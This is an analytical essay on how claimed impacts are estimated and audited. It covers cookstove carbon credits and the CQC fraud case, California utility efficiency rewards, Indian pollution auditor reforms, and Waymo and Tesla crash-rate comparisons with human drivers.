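Developers of cookstove projects give or sell households a stove that burns less wood, or a cleaner fuel, than the one they had. Researchers have only begun to study whether those households would have bought a better stove anyway. Most of the dispute is about how much each stove saves. For a wood stove, the calculation is roughly:

credits = stoves × share in use × wood saved per stove × non-renewable share × carbon dioxide per tonne of wood

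The non-renewable share is the proportion of the wood people cut that new growth does not replace. Saving the rest does little for the climate if new trees absorb the carbon dioxide from burning it.

Because the terms are multiplied together, moderate exaggerations in each can produce a large one in the total. Suppose a developer distributes 10,000 stoves and claims that 90 per cent are in use, that each saves 2 tonnes of wood a year and that 90 per cent of the wood is non-renewable. At 1.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood, the project earns 28,350 credits a year. If 60 per cent of the stoves are actually in use, each saves 1.2 tonnes and 40 per cent of the wood is non-renewable, the project should earn 5,040. The claim is 5.6 times too high, even though no single figure behind it is more than 2.25 times too high.

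Developers usually rely on infrequent, simple surveys to find out whether people use the stoves. Probst and colleagues point out that people may tell the developer what they think it wants to hear. This is presumably more likely if the developer gave them the stove. A developer can instead weigh the wood a household burns over several days, but people may cook differently while someone is watching. Some methods use laboratory efficiency ratings, which don't account for people leaving the stove door open or using the old stove alongside the new one.

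A randomised controlled trial avoids most of these problems. Aung and others, whose work Probst and colleagues review, ran one on a CDM-approved project in India. They randomly gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households and used the rest as a control group. The new stoves made no statistically significant difference to wood use. Of the households that received one, 40 per cent kept using their old stove as well, and the researchers suspected that some had started cooking larger meals. The trial was small and covered only one project, so it cannot give a reliable average for all cookstove projects.

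Probst and colleagues also describe a study in which Gill-Wiehl and others recalculated the credits of 51 cookstove projects, replacing the developers' assumptions about usage, fuel and non-renewable wood with values from published research. The projects had probably achieved 10.9 per cent of the reductions they claimed, so they had claimed about nine times what they achieved. Unlike a trial, this method relies on published regional averages, which may be wrong for a particular village. The estimate also took no account of households that would have bought a stove anyway, so the true figure could be lower still.

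The results varied considerably between methods. The risk of over-crediting was lowest under a method from Gold Standard, a certifier that competes with Verra, in which the developer meters stove or fuel use directly. With a meter, the developer doesn't have to rely on users' memories, but must still estimate what users would have burned without the new stove.

### The CQC fraud case

In October 2024, US authorities brought the first federal cases over fraud in the voluntary carbon market, where companies buy credits by choice. The cases concerned the cookstove developer CQC Impact Investors, also known as C-Quest Capital, and its former executives (Holland & Knight, 2024).

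*U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the prosecutors' account. In August 2021, survey results from two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia implied only about half of the emission reductions CQC had expected. Kenneth Newcombe, the chief executive, wrote that this was "a disaster for us". Tridip Goswami, the head of carbon accounting, told him and Jason Steele, the chief operating officer, that the only option left was to "revise" the results. Prosecutors allege that the three men agreed to manipulate the data and had someone outside the company fill in false survey forms to match.

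Prosecutors also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt missing and broken stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working. Because the sample results are applied to the whole project, fixing 20 stoves in a sample of 100 would let a project with 50,000 stoves claim credits for another 10,000. According to the indictment, CQC obtained millions of extra credits in these ways, and Newcombe and others used the resulting figures to persuade an investor to commit up to $250 million.

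Most of the cases against the company ended quickly. Prosecutors declined to charge CQC because it had voluntarily reported the misconduct, cooperated fully, fired the employees involved and agreed to cancel as many credits as it had improperly obtained. CQC paid a $1 million penalty to settle with the CFTC (2024), the federal commodities regulator, and also settled with the SEC, the securities regulator, over false statements to investors. Verra, which had issued the credits, reviewed 22 of CQC's 26 cookstove projects and found that they had received 5,004,915 too many credits. It cancelled that many at CQC's request.

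Steele pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy and agreed to cooperate with the government. Newcombe and Goswami face criminal charges including wire fraud and commodities fraud, and are presumed innocent. In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up Newcombe's case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, 2025). In May 2026, the Climate Litigation Database still listed the status of *United States v. Newcombe* as "Indictment unsealed". For *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Newcombe*, the regulator's civil suit, it listed only the original complaint.

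Fabricated data are easier to prosecute than an optimistic baseline because the developer's own records contradict them. The emails show both the original result and the decision to change it, if they are as prosecutors describe them. A developer who picks the highest of several plausible figures for non-renewable wood leaves no such evidence, and can cite a published study and an approved method to support the choice.

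The indictment also uses Verra's method as its standard, alleging that CQC received credits for reductions it had not achieved under that method. A company that surveyed its customers honestly and followed a generous method could have over-claimed by more without breaking any law. Ostfeld (2025) says in *Offsetting Accountability*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., that CQC played a central role in developing the method it used, and that Verra approved the method while Newcombe sat on Verra's board.

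Prosecutors did not know about the misconduct until the company, CQC, told them, even though the evidence included false forms, incriminating emails and stoves that anyone could have inspected.

### The record across project types

Fraud of this kind probably explains little of the over-crediting. Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies covering 2,346 projects of several types and compared the credits issued with the reductions that the studies supported. They estimate that less than 16 per cent of the credits represented real reductions, though their totals give a share slightly above 16 per cent. Of the 972 million credits, 812 million probably did not represent real reductions. The five million credits that Verra cancelled in the CQC case equal about 0.6 per cent of those 812 million.

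| Project type | Share of credits matched by real reductions |
|---|---|
| Wind power, China | 0% (no significant effect found) |
| Improved forest management, US | 0% (no significant effect found) |
| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destruction of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants | 68% |

The studies of wind power and forest management found no statistically significant reduction in emissions, and Probst and colleagues recorded both as zero. The studies could have missed a real but modest effect. Both project types are among the three largest sources of the shortfall, so this choice affects the overall figure.

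The evidence for wind is also indirect. It comes from Chan and Huenteler, who found no significant sign that Chinese wind farms with CDM money were less financially viable than those without it. This suggests that the farms did not need the money, but it does not measure emissions. Probst and colleagues left the Indian wind study out of this calculation because it identifies only the most obvious free riders and gives no central estimate. Wind farms in China and India still make up 1,966 of the 2,346 projects, so the evidence is less varied than the number of projects suggests.

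HFC-23 projects have a very poor reputation despite having the best figure in the table. A factory has little reason to destroy this potent greenhouse gas unless someone pays or forces it to, so additionality is fairly easy to establish. But credits for destroying the gas were worth much more than the refrigerant the factories sold. Calel and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to make more of the gas so that they could be paid to destroy it. Because the factories raised their baseline by actually producing the pollution, checking the accuracy of their reports would not have exposed the problem.

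Romm and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and concluded that the most widely used programmes often overestimate their impact by a factor of five to ten or more. They rely partly on Probst and colleagues, so their review is not fully independent confirmation. They also cite a similarly negative analysis done for the European Commission in 2016, eight years before the work of Probst and colleagues. According to that analysis, 85 per cent of the CDM projects it covered were unlikely to deliver additional and accurately counted reductions, and only 2 per cent were highly likely to do so.

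### Which types can be repaired

Romm and colleagues call the problems of many popular project types intractable, but they make exceptions for some kinds of carbon removal, some cookstove methods and landfill gas capture. They say these can still be mismanaged but lack the fundamental flaws of the rest of the market.

The baseline is easier to estimate for a few types of project, such as those that burn landfill gas. Rotting waste gives off methane, and an operator that burns the gas can meter how much it destroys. Where the law does not require this and the gas is not worth selling, the operator would let most of it escape without credits. The baseline then depends mainly on a meter and a reading of the law, both of which an auditor can check. A cookstove developer can make part of its claim checkable by metering fuel. A wind farm developer can meter every unit of electricity, but the doubtful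 part of its claim is that it would not have built the farm without credits.

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, which succeeds the CDM, addresses the problem partly by requiring baselines below business as usual, under rules that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021. A method can base them on the best available technology that is economically feasible, the average emissions of the best-performing comparable projects, or actual or past emissions adjusted downwards. In 2025 the mechanism's supervisory body added a standard that tightens baselines over time. Developers must also show that the project would not have gone ahead without the credits, taking existing laws and policies into account.

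Stricter baselines give each project fewer credits, which helps when a project needs the credits but overstates its reductions. They do much less about free riders. Suppose a wind farm replaces coal power that would have emitted 100,000 tonnes a year, and the rules lower its baseline by 10 per cent. It earns 90,000 credits instead of 100,000, but if the developer would have built it anyway, it should earn none. In the earlier example, where 55 per cent of approved projects were free riders, the regulator would have to cut every project's credits by 55 per cent to make the total correct, assuming projects of equal size. Some developers who needed the money would then drop out, while the free riders would still build.

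The new mechanism therefore still needs a good test of additionality, and for projects like wind farms that probably means relying on the developer's finances again. *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), from the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, quotes Romm and colleagues, who write that the rules governments finalised in 2024 restate old principles "with the specious expectation that this time the outcomes might differ significantly". Their criticism seems about right for large wind farms, but it may be too harsh on projects such as landfill gas, where a lower baseline and a meter address most of the uncertainty.

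## Energy-saving programmes and pollution audits

A regulator judging a wind farm has to decide whether the whole project is a free rider. An energy-saving programme with thousands of customers is bound to include some free riders, so its regulator has to estimate their share. Regulators in parts of the United States have done this routinely for decades, and the results show how reliable such checks are when money depends on them.

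Electricity and gas companies normally earn their profits by supplying energy and building the equipment to deliver it. Many states therefore require or pay them to help customers use less. A utility might offer rebates on efficient fridges, insulate homes, or pay manufacturers to cut the price of light bulbs. Customers fund these programmes through their bills. By 2011, 21 states also let utility shareholders earn something extra from the programmes (Chandrashekeran, Zuckerman and Deason, 2014, *Raising the Stakes for Energy Efficiency*).

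### From gross savings to net savings

Gross savings are the energy saved by all the equipment a programme subsidised, compared with less efficient equipment. Net savings are the savings that the programme caused. To calculate net savings, an evaluator starts with gross savings, subtracts the savings of free riders, who would have bought the equipment anyway, and adds spillover, which is savings that the programme prompts but does not subsidise. For example, a customer who gets a rebate on a fridge might then buy an efficient dishwasher without a rebate.

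net savings = gross savings × (1 − free-rider share + spillover share)

Suppose a programme has gross savings of 100 units, free riders account for 35 per cent of them, and spillover adds 5 per cent. Net savings are 100 × (1 − 0.35 + 0.05), or 70 units. The multiplier, here 0.7, is the net-to-gross ratio. California's ratio left out spillover, so the same programme's net savings there would have been 65 units.

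Evaluators can check much of the gross figure by visiting homes, counting what people have installed and metering how long they use it. The free-rider share is harder to check, because it depends on what customers would have done without the programme. Asking them provides only weak evidence, because the question is hypothetical and they may not know the answer. Someone who likes to seem thrifty may say they would have bought the efficient model anyway, while someone who wants the rebates to continue has a reason to say the opposite. If the utility paid the manufacturer, a shopper may not know there was a discount. Evaluators can ask shopkeepers and suppliers instead, but these businesses profit from the subsidised sales.

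Evaluators can also analyse sales data or compare customers with a control group. California's evaluators combined several of these methods to study a programme that sold tens of millions of discounted compact fluorescent bulbs, and got very different answers. Chandrashekeran and colleagues report that estimates of the free-rider share ranged from 48 to 80 per cent for home improvement stores, from 0 to 82 per cent for discount stores and from 19 to 89 per cent for grocery stores. If gross savings were 100 units, net savings would be between 11 and 81 units under the grocery store estimates.

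Part of the trouble was that nobody had collected enough data on how common the bulbs were before the programme began. There is also a conceptual problem. Earlier subsidies had helped make the bulbs cheap and familiar, so some people who would now have bought them anyway would do so only because of past programmes. Counting these people as free riders is correct for the current programme but leaves out part of what the programmes achieved together.

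### California's rewards for 2006 to 2008

In 2007 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) adopted a scheme that gave the state's four big investor-owned utilities a share of the money their programmes saved customers. A utility that averaged at least 85 per cent of its savings targets would receive 9 per cent of the net benefits, and one that averaged 100 per cent would receive 12 per cent, provided it did not fall too far short on any single target. A utility below 65 per cent on any target would pay a penalty. A utility in between would neither gain nor lose. The CPUC capped total rewards and total penalties at $450 million each.

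These thresholds made small errors expensive, and no evaluator could measure savings precisely enough to avoid such errors. If a utility's programmes had net benefits of $1 billion, an estimate of 85 per cent would earn it $90 million, while an estimate of 84 per cent would earn it nothing.

The CPUC planned to pay instalments while the programmes were running, based largely on assumptions made in advance, and then correct the total using evaluations done afterwards. It put its own staff in charge of the evaluations and hired outside consultants to do most of the work. But the evaluators' first report was late, so the CPUC based the first instalment, about $82 million, on the utilities' own reports. As a precaution, it held back 65 per cent of the claimed reward instead of the usual 35 per cent.

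In the final evaluation, published in July 2010, the evaluators found that the utilities had met, on average, 66 to 74 per cent of their targets. The utilities had reported reaching 160 per cent, according to *California utilities dinged over efficiency goal*, a news story carried by Electricity Forum. The evaluators still credited the programmes with saving more than 6,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 3 per cent of the state's electricity sales, for $2.1 billion of customers' money.

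The CPUC's *Decision Regarding the Risk/Reward Incentive Mechanism Earnings True-Up for 2006-2008* (2010) sets out how much the utilities would have earned under different assumptions.

| Basis for the reward | Total for the utilities |
|---|---|
| Utilities' own net savings | About $400 million |
| Evaluators' savings per item and installation rates, without their free-rider shares | About $200 million |
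| Evaluators' net savings | About $29 million, with nothing for PG&E |
| What the CPUC awarded | $212 million |

The free-rider shares, the least certain numbers in the calculation, seem to account for more than $150 million of the fall from $200 million to $29 million, though the thresholds exaggerated their effect.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had the most to lose. It was entitled to $180 million by its own figures. On the evaluators' figures, it would have had to give back about $75 million because it narrowly missed the 65 per cent threshold for reducing peak demand, despite achieving more than 70 per cent of its other targets.

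### The dispute over the evaluation

The utilities criticised the evaluation for poor sampling and for relying on people's own reports of free riding. This was a fair criticism of the surveys, but it did not make the utilities' alternative any better. They wanted to keep using free-rider shares from a 2005 database, which predated the programmes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sided with the utilities, so not everyone who favoured the higher savings figures stood to profit from them. The CPUC's own ratepayer advocates and The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, wanted the commission to use the evaluation.

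In December 2010 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to abandon the planned correction. They kept most of the ex ante assumptions, used the evaluators' installation rates, and replaced the 9 and 12 per cent shares with a flat 7 per cent. The majority argued that a utility should not lose money because of changes it could neither foresee nor respond to in time. They acknowledged that customers now faced a greater risk of paying for savings the programmes had not caused, and lowered the percentage to compensate. They described the choice of 7 per cent as a matter of judgement.

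The majority's argument about timing was reasonable. The CPUC had adopted the scheme more than halfway through the three years, and the final evaluation came out after the programmes had ended. By then a utility could raise its reward only by disputing the evaluation.

The claim that the utilities could not have foreseen the problem is less convincing. Chandrashekeran and colleagues report that in 2005, while the utilities were designing their programmes, CPUC staff and others warned them that the assumed net-to-gross ratios looked too high, particularly for lighting. The utilities acknowledged the concern but kept using the higher ratios. The eventual revisions were larger than anyone expected, but their direction was no surprise. Lighting also supplied more than half of the electricity savings, and utility staff said in interviews that the potential reward was one reason for emphasising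 it. The scheme had encouraged the utilities to expand a programme that had some of the most doubtful savings.

Some people at the CPUC thought the utilities were overstating their savings, while some at the utilities thought the CPUC had designed the evaluation to keep payments low. Chandrashekeran and colleagues doubt that a better method would have ended the conflict, because neither side believed the other was estimating in good faith. That seems right for free-rider shares, where estimates varied so widely that each side could find a study to support its position.

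In 2015 the CPUC agreed to reconsider the awards, and the consumer advocates asked that PG&E return all of its $104.1 million. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Settlement Agreement* (2016) approved a compromise in which PG&E returned $29.1 million over five years. Southern California Edison agreed to return $13.5 million, and the other two utilities were still negotiating late in 2016. Because of the settlements, the CPUC did not have to rule on whose estimates were right. Eight years after the programmes ended, it had never fully tested the competing evidence at a hearing.

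### What California did next

For the 2010 to 2012 programmes, the CPUC avoided the argument by mostly paying utilities a percentage of what they spent instead of rewarding savings. In 2013 it returned to rewarding savings but dropped the penalties and thresholds, so a small change in an estimate could change the payment only slightly.

The new scheme also limited what the parties had to argue about. According to the CPUC's *Resolution E-4807* (2016), the commission fixed the ex ante savings for ordinary equipment and paid on those figures. It used ex post evaluation only for custom projects and for equipment on a published list of uncertain cases. It also paid utilities for cooperating with its staff's review of their forecasts, scoring them on factors such as the quality of their submissions and whether they had followed earlier advice. For 2015 the four utilities scored between 41 and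 44 per cent, compared with 53 to 70 per cent the year before. Awards in 2016 totalled about $41 million.

In November 2020 the CPUC suspended the rewards for programmes from 2021 onwards, until it could decide whether a new version was feasible. The underlying calculation is still routine. The CPUC's savings values for 2026 include net-to-gross ratios and draw on evaluations of programmes from 2021 and 2022. California's publicly owned utilities, which have no shareholders to reward, also report net figures. *Energy Efficiency in California's Public Power Sector* (2026), a report from SCPPA, an association of these utilities, puts their latest annual net savings at more than 249 gigawatt-hours, at a cost of more than $190 million.

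California has also tried to rely more on meters. A state law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the CPUC to take into account reductions in customers' metered energy use, adjusted for conditions such as the weather. Meters help measure gross savings because they show whether new insulation or a new boiler is working as promised, but they do not identify free riders. If two neighbours install the same insulation, and one would have done so without the rebate, both meters may show the same reduction.

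### A trial of home insulation in Michigan

A randomised controlled trial measures net savings without needing an estimate of the free-rider share. If some households in the control group insulate their homes on their own, their energy use falls too, so comparing the two groups subtracts the savings that would have happened without the programme.

Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, ran such a trial on the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home energy efficiency programme in the United States. It insulates low-income families' homes and makes other improvements at no cost to them. The sample was 34,161 low-income households in Michigan, according to *Reducing Energy Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions through Energy Efficient Retrofits*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

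The researchers chose households at random, encouraged them to apply for home insulation and helped them with the paperwork. The other households in the sample received no encouragement or help but could still apply. The encouragement raised participation by only about 5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of the programme itself, the researchers divided the difference in energy use between the two groups by the difference in participation. For example, if average energy use were 1 per cent lower in the encouraged group and participation were 5 percentage points higher, the extra participants would have saved an average of about 20 per cent.

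The improvements cut energy use by 10 to 20 per cent, far less than the programme's engineering model had projected. In their 2015 working paper, Fowlie and colleagues estimated that projected savings were about 2.5 times actual savings, and in the published version they raised this to more than three times. The work cost about twice as much as the energy it saved. Even counting the wider benefits to society, the working paper's estimate of the average return was about −9.5 per cent a year.

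The model seems to have been the main source of the error. Another possible explanation is that families kept their homes warmer once heating became cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect, but the researchers checked indoor temperatures and found no significant increase.

The result is limited to one state and to households that applied because someone encouraged them, who may differ from those who apply on their own. Few low-income families would have paid for this work themselves, so free riding cannot explain much of the gap. In California, the argument was mainly about how much to subtract for free riders, but the Michigan trial suggests that the gross figure can be just as wrong. If the gross savings of 100 units in the earlier example were really 40, a correct net-to-gross ratio of 0.7 would give net savings of only 28.

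### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

California was unusual in putting its regulator in charge of evaluation. Utilities ran the evaluations in nine of the 18 states that rewarded utility shareholders for saving energy, according to a survey cited by Chandrashekeran and colleagues. An auditor who depends on a company for work, as carbon credit verifiers usually do, has a reason to be lenient, because a strict auditor may lose the client to a competitor.

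The best test of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years. The study covered all 473 plants eligible for the audits in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 plants under the new rules and left the others under the old system as a control group.

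According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the researchers changed the rules by assigning an auditor to each plant at random and paying a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could neither choose its auditor nor withhold payment. They set the fee high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency then returned to a random sample of the plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

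Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for particulates (fine solid matter that pollutes the air), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent were. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit.

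Duflo and colleagues found that the plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. This is a modest reduction, but the researchers had changed only how auditors were assigned, paid and supervised, not the pollution limits or the penalties. The plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports.

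The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. For instance, random assignment might achieve little if the plant still paid the auditor or if nobody checked the auditor's measurements.

### Applying the Gujarat result to counterfactuals

The Gujarat auditors measured present emissions rather than estimating a counterfactual. A second team could visit the same chimney two weeks later and check whether the first had told the truth, but no team can measure how much wood a village would have burned without its new cookstoves. An accuracy bonus has the same limitation, because the regulator has to know the right answer to pay it.

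The reform should work well for the observable part of an impact estimate, such as how many stoves are in use, how many bulbs people have installed or how much forest is still standing. In the CQC cookstove case, a surprise visit to a different sample would have made the alleged stove repairs much harder to hide.

Independence should also help a little with the baseline, because an auditor who does not need the developer's approval has less reason to accept the most generous of several defensible figures. But narrowing the range of those figures takes better data or a control group. California's evaluators already worked for the regulator, not the utilities, and their methods still gave very different free-rider shares for the same type of shop.

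A randomised trial on a sample of programmes is probably the closest thing to a repeat visit. A regulator could compare each developer's projections with the results of a few trials, then adjust the projections for similar untested programmes. If trials repeatedly showed a third of the projected savings, as in Michigan, the regulator could cut every such projection by two-thirds. This suits programmes that treat thousands of similar homes, but it would help much less with a single forest or wind farm.

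### India's audit rules of 2025

The Indian government has since adopted part of the Gujarat design nationwide, through the Environment Audit Rules it issued on 29 August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules create a system for certifying and registering private auditors, give them a code of conduct and provide for assigning them at random. The auditors are meant to supplement the state pollution boards' inspectors, who are too few for the work.

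The published rules leave the auditors' fees, how they are paid and the method of random assignment to separate government guidelines, according to a *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* on the rules. Those guidelines will determine how closely the national system resembles the one that worked in Gujarat. Even if a plant cannot choose its auditor, a plant that pays the auditor directly could still delay payment or dispute the bill after an unwelcome report.

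Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) quotes experts who doubt that the auditors will be independent enough, and notes that the pollution boards have limited capacity to penalise the violations auditors report. Honest audits led plants in Gujarat to cut their emissions, but plants have little reason to do so if they expect no penalty.

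## Driverless cars and the crashes they avoid

The counterfactual is easier to estimate for driverless cars than for cookstoves, because human drivers still cover billions of miles a year in the same cities and police record many of their crashes. Outsiders can use those records to check the developer's estimate.

Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes an unusually detailed estimate of the crashes its cars avoid. It has an interest in a high figure because it needs riders' trust and regulators' permission to expand. Waymo reports on its safety pages that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

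### From crash rates to avoided crashes

The calculation is:

avoided crashes = miles driven × (human crash rate − driverless crash rate)

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It calculates the baseline human rate by dividing the number of vehicles in police-recorded crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are generally more frequent in dense parts of a city.

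Police records miss many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report even slight injuries. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for them.

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles and has 80 injury crashes. Police records for the city show 2 injury crashes per million miles, so human drivers would have had 200, and the fleet has avoided 120 of them, or 60 per cent. If police hear of only two-thirds of injury crashes, the true human rate is 3 per million, and the fleet has avoided 220 of 300, or 73 per cent. If the fleet also works in neighbourhoods where crashes are 1.5 times as frequent, the human rate becomes 4.5 per million, and the fleet has avoided 370 of 450, or 82 per cent. The two adjustments roughly triple the estimate of avoided crashes, although the cars'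 driving is the same in each case.

Here are Waymo's results, with rates per million miles.

| Outcome | What counts | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Someone in the crash reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag | An airbag fires in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

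Each outcome includes crashes that were another driver's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. Waymo corrects only the injury benchmark for unreported crashes.

Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with injuries, against an expected 1,023. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 182, the 95 per cent range for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 per cent. The range for crashes with serious injuries is wider, at roughly 85 to 99 per cent, because there were only about three, against 58 expected.

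These ranges leave out errors in the benchmark, which are probably larger. Waymo acknowledges that the 32 per cent correction is a national estimate that may not suit its cities, and that the correction's uncertainty is hard to calculate. Without the correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction 74 per cent. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the benefit to disappear, which is a much larger margin for error than forest developers had.

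### Why deaths need more miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo's 271 million miles provide little evidence about them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four cities where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

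If human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes over a given distance, a fleet half as deadly would be expected to have three. But a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so three fatal crashes would not establish that the fleet was safer. Waymo's current comparison has 1,023 injury crashes, and the company would need to drive about 46 billion miles before human drivers would have had that many fatal crashes over the same distance.

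Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately, and includes them in the "serious injury or worse" category. A large fall in that category makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, but not necessarily by the same percentage.

### What outsiders can check

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency publishes the reports and can investigate companies whose reports look inconsistent. It reached a consent order with Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, after Cruise failed to report fully on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A company could still describe a crash misleadingly, but a serious crash usually has witnesses and often a police report.

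Waymo also publishes its mileage, the identification number of each crash and the files behind its benchmark. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that no other company shares the mileage data that researchers need to calculate a crash rate, and that Waymo supports stronger reporting rules. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, so outsiders still have to rely on Waymo's own figures for how far its cars drove.

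Changes to the reporting rules can also end a comparison. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, but kept the requirement for others, such as those in which the driverless car hit another vehicle. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it dropped its comparison of all crashes, however minor, because no human benchmark has the same mixture. Companies must still report crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag, so the main results were unaffected.

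Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. An early paper, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, 2023), covered far fewer miles but reported 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to the current figure. Peer reviewers can spot a poor method, but they do not usually check whether the underlying reports are true.

Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because they don't depend on what people tell the police. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, which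 makes it a weaker independent check, though Swiss Re has its own reasons to want accurate claim rates.

*Rise of the machines* is more independent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, paid for the work. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies, but they used a different method here. They read the reports of driverless car crashes and removed those that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They kept doubtful cases, which works against Waymo.

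After these exclusions, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75 per cent. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, with a range of 68 to 89 per cent. Reports on seven of the 64 crashes did not make clear how badly anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries and none of the human drivers' unclear cases did, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 72 per cent.

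### The disagreement over San Francisco

The two estimates for injuries, 82 and 81 per cent, are close, but their baselines differ greatly. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate.

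The two sources also count Waymo's own crashes differently. Waymo includes minor complaints of injury that Teoh and colleagues judged nobody would have reported to the police, so its crash rate for its own cars is higher too. Comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the lower human rate of 1.27 would be unfair to the company, because it would count minor injuries only for Waymo's cars. Even on that comparison, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 47 per cent lower.

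Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate for crashes of all kinds was 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 76 per cent lower in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco. Waymo's release notes say that police records in California miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there, too few to support a conclusion.

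The evidence for fewer injury crashes on city streets is therefore strong, but it covers only Waymo, and the exact percentage reduction depends on the benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found a lower crash rate for Waymo but a much higher one for Cruise.

### Tesla's comparisons

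Tesla's published comparisons are much harder to interpret. For years its Vehicle Safety Report has listed the miles driven per crash with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, beside a far lower figure for the average US driver. A driver must take over when Autopilot makes a mistake, so the Autopilot figure measures the driver and the software together.

Critics object that people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 3 on other roads, and drive the same distance on both, for an average of 2. A system used only on freeways would appear to halve the crash rate even if it had no effect on safety.

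The drivers and cars differ as well. The average includes old cars without modern safety features, and Tesla owners may be more careful than drivers in general. Drivers also create a selection effect by choosing when to switch the system on, since they may leave it off in heavy rain or confusing traffic.

Tesla has mainly counted crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while critics say the national figure includes milder ones. Waymo's benchmarks show how much this could matter. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles but only 1.06 in which their own vehicle's airbag deploys. Comparing the second rate with the first would show a 72 per cent reduction, even though both rates describe the same drivers.

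Tesla maintains that its technology makes driving safer. It counts crashes in which the driver switched Autopilot off within five seconds of impact, which answers the suspicion that crashes go uncounted when the system disengages just beforehand. It has also published separate figures for highways and other roads, which partly address the road-mix problem. But outsiders would need mileage and crash records for each location to rebuild the comparison as they can for Waymo.

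### What the average leaves out

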